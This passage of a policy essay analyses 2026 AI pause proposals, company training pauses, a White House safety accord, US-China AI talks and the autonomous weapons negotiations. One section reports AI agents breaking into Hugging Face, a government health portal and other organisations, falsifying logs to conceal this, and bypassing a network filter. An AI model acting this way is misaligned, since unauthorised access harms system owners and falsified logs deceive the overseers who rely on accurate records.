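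Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that the department could inspect powerful models before their release and order companies to modify or disable dangerous ones. The bill also calls for international agreements to stop anyone from developing superintelligence abroad, but the American pause would not have to wait for them. If Congress passed the bill, the United States would pause while in the lead and before China had agreed to anything, which would be hard to dismiss as a bargaining trick. The pause would also give China a chance to catch up, in about seven months on Finke's estimate. Critics warn that slowing American development could make the country less competitive.

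However, sponsors risk very little by introducing a bill. Both versions are still in committee and will lapse when Congress ends its term in early January. Sanders intends to reintroduce his in the next Congress, according to TechRadar, and Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. But Trump could veto the bill, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override him. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, whereas the bill would require companies to get government authorisation.

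Some Democrats might vote for the bill because they expected a veto, just as governments made many of the disarmament offers of the 1950s expecting a refusal. The vote could bind those Democrats in a similar way. If a Democrat won the presidency in 2028, members who had voted for a pause would have to explain why they no longer wanted one.

Voters have weighed in more on data centres than on superintelligence. Landes counts roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in November, and about 33 restrictive ones passed. Earlier in the year, Sanders and other lawmakers had proposed a moratorium on building AI data centres, which inspectors could check more easily than a halt to training. But Landes points out that the voters were worried mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Their votes therefore don't amount to support for an AI pause, and they might be happy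 for the companies to build elsewhere.

### What companies did after their agents broke into other systems

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened one of the industry's best-known promises, a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the revised policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change makes commercial sense, because a company that stops alone may lose customers to a less careful one. But the policy no longer promises a pause when rivals are close, which is when Anthropic is most likely to face pressure to cut corners.

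That summer, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got into computers without permission. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they were doing, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests.

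OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped some of their work. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent bypassed a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause training and other work involving tools for its most capable models until it was confident that it had better safeguards.

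These pauses took time that the companies would rather have spent competing, so they are better evidence of concern than an open letter. They are still very different from an arms control moratorium, because each company decided when to stop and restart, gave its rivals no way to check, and did not make its pause depend on anyone else's. The companies acted much like an airline that grounds its planes to fix a fault and expects to fly them again. The pauses also came after the break-ins, when carrying on as before would have been hard to defend.

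Companies that claim a pause would be unmanageable have now carried out several short ones, so a developer evidently can stop a large training programme at short notice if it wants to. A halt lasting years would be much harder, because staff would leave and investors would want their money back.

### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI business. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) (roughly, "Who watches over artificial intelligence?"), Trump called it morally binding and praised the companies' self-regulation.

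The signatories promised to monitor their models' capabilities, set up internal teams to do this, and work with independent auditors. An independent committee would oversee the teams. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the first deadlines, which the companies set at a meeting with members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

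| Deadline | What each company has said it will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how it will introduce internal controls, including ones to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance |

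None of these steps would oblige a company to stop training a model, delay its release or give up a planned data centre. If an auditor found a model dangerous, the company could consider the report and carry on. Each company also hires its own auditor, so the audits are a weak version of the inspections that would make an arms control offer credible. The signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).

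The accord could still help anyone who later wanted a pause. Inspectors would need standards for auditing a developer's internal controls, and the companies stressed the importance of developing such standards. A government could also enforce a halt more easily if every large developer already had a safety team and an auditor who knew its systems. But the accord includes no Chinese company, and the federal unit that coordinates the administration's AI work is meant to keep the United States leading the world in the technology. Trump created the unit in October under Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence.

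### American and Chinese talks since 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. The two sides issued no joint statement.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The promise was sensible, but neither country was known to want a machine to make those decisions, so neither gave up anything it had planned. They also set up no way to verify the promise.

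The dialogue and incident channel agreed in September 2026 are broader. The White House said the dialogue would cover the "risks and benefits" of AI, as Berkowitz reported. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue should also help prevent misunderstandings between them (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

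The incident channel needs much more work before anyone can rely on it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Specialists interviewed by VOA suggested different events that might justify a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, mentioned an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would probably produce far more alerts than Chan's.

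Triolo also thinks that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, because it cannot share information it doesn't have. A reporting law would be a better sign of commitment than another summit statement, because it would impose costs on domestic companies and a government that wanted to keep its accidents secret would be reluctant to pass one.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced their understanding on military AI the next day but described it in two different ways. As quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The second version would allow a drone to attack on its own during an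 operation that a general had approved.

Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide about life and death") raises the same difficulty, asking whether a commander would have to approve each attack or only the operation as a whole. It also reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but not any limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding therefore has no agreed text, definitions or inspections, and neither leader had to give anything up to make it. A written version with an agreed definition of human involvement would be a real advance. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

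Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the present relationship allows, according to VOA. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, is more hopeful and says even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later ones. Nuclear arms control also began with small measures, including the hotline set up in 1963, but the superpowers built thousands more warheads after that.

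### Why neither government wants to slow down

Trump objects to limits on AI mainly because he thinks the United States is winning. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he called the technology the greatest transformation since the Industrial Revolution, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. He admitted it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but said the United States would not allow anything to "control or stifle" it.

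Bessent argues that American companies must keep their lead in AI because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. On this view, a serious attack with a Chinese model would be a reason for American companies to develop AI faster.

Xi has sounded more cautious. In Shenzhen, he urged the United States and China to address AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But supporting human control doesn't require a government to slow AI development, and Beijing has not publicly offered to limit AI training by its own developers.

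Chinese officials and analysts have good reason to suspect that a limit proposed by Washington would be a trap, since a halt would preserve the American lead, which Bessent has openly said he wants to maintain. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department again tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. A Chinese official who heard an American call for a pause that week could reasonably have seen it as another export control. McGuire adds that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives it little reason to stop while it is behind.

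The United States could make an offer more convincing by including something China wants, such as access to better chips. That access is less valuable than it used to be. Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips that the United States allows them to buy, because they are trying to build their own. Bessent, however, thinks they are "probably many years behind". Better chips would also help China overtake a paused United States sooner.

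### The campaign to ban autonomous weapons

Diplomats have had much more practice at negotiating a ban on some military uses of AI. In 2013 a group of non-governmental organisations, including Human Rights Watch, launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. They demanded a ban on developing, making and using fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. Governments began discussing these weapons the following year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a forum that had failed to ban landmines.

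The demands have become more modest since then. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, now wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). A weapon that shoots down incoming missiles without a human order could remain legal under such a treaty. The narrower proposal is easier for governments to support, but it has not persuaded the governments whose support matters most.

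UN resolutions on autonomous weapons pass easily, but they do not oblige any state to negotiate. The General Assembly passed its first in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and a second a year later by 166 to 3. The United States voted for both but opposed another in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, calling for negotiations. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block an agreement there.

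The arithmetic of consensus is discouraging even without a determined opponent. If each of the 128 members had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, and they decided independently, the chance that all of them would accept it would be

0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28

Governments influence each other's decisions, and a reluctant one may give way when it finds itself alone. But the autonomous weapons talks had determined opponents. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in September, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that American and Russian opposition had raised doubts about whether the talks would produce any rules.

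The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November for a review conference to assess the treaty and decide what to do next. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted governments to reach a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that they at least start negotiating one, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

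Russia led the opposition, using delaying tactics from the first day. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* ("The killer robots are already here"), citing the *Guardian*, says that diplomats accused Russia of acting in bad faith. They contrasted it with the United States, which also did not want a binding treaty but looked for wording that everyone could accept. The talks ran through the last night and ended shortly before five on Saturday morning.

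The members agreed to spend two more years developing an international instrument. A group of government experts will work on it by consensus and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Campaigners were much less pleased, and Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed to go on talking "for the 14th year". Both reactions are fair, since governments have never before agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons in this forum, but Russia can still stop the draft from becoming law.

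In Geneva, the positions states took were more informative than their speeches about human control. While the conference was meeting, Trump and Xi reached their understanding that humans must take part in military decisions. American diplomats mentioned those talks in Geneva but would not accept a binding treaty on the subject. The United States probably wants to remain free to change its mind, since it was willing to make the promise to a rival in private but not in a treaty. China expressed support for a new protocol, or at least openness to one, according to Antena 3. But China risked little by doing so while Russia was certain to object, and its position might not survive a change in Russia's.

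Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, which are all developing weapons that use AI, preferred a non-binding agreement. The seven states that proposed negotiations generally have smaller arms industries. Support for the ban therefore tends to be strongest among states that would give up the least, as it was for the nuclear weapons ban of 2017.

Supporters could leave the consensus forum and write a treaty with willing states, probably quickly, as others did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the United States would stay outside it, and members that felt threatened by armies with autonomous weapons might later leave, as Russia's neighbours left the landmine treaty. If supporters wait until 2028 instead, governments whose armies buy drones that can attack on their own in the meantime will have another reason to vote against a ban. Activists say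 such drones have already appeared in some wars, though not yet on a large scale.
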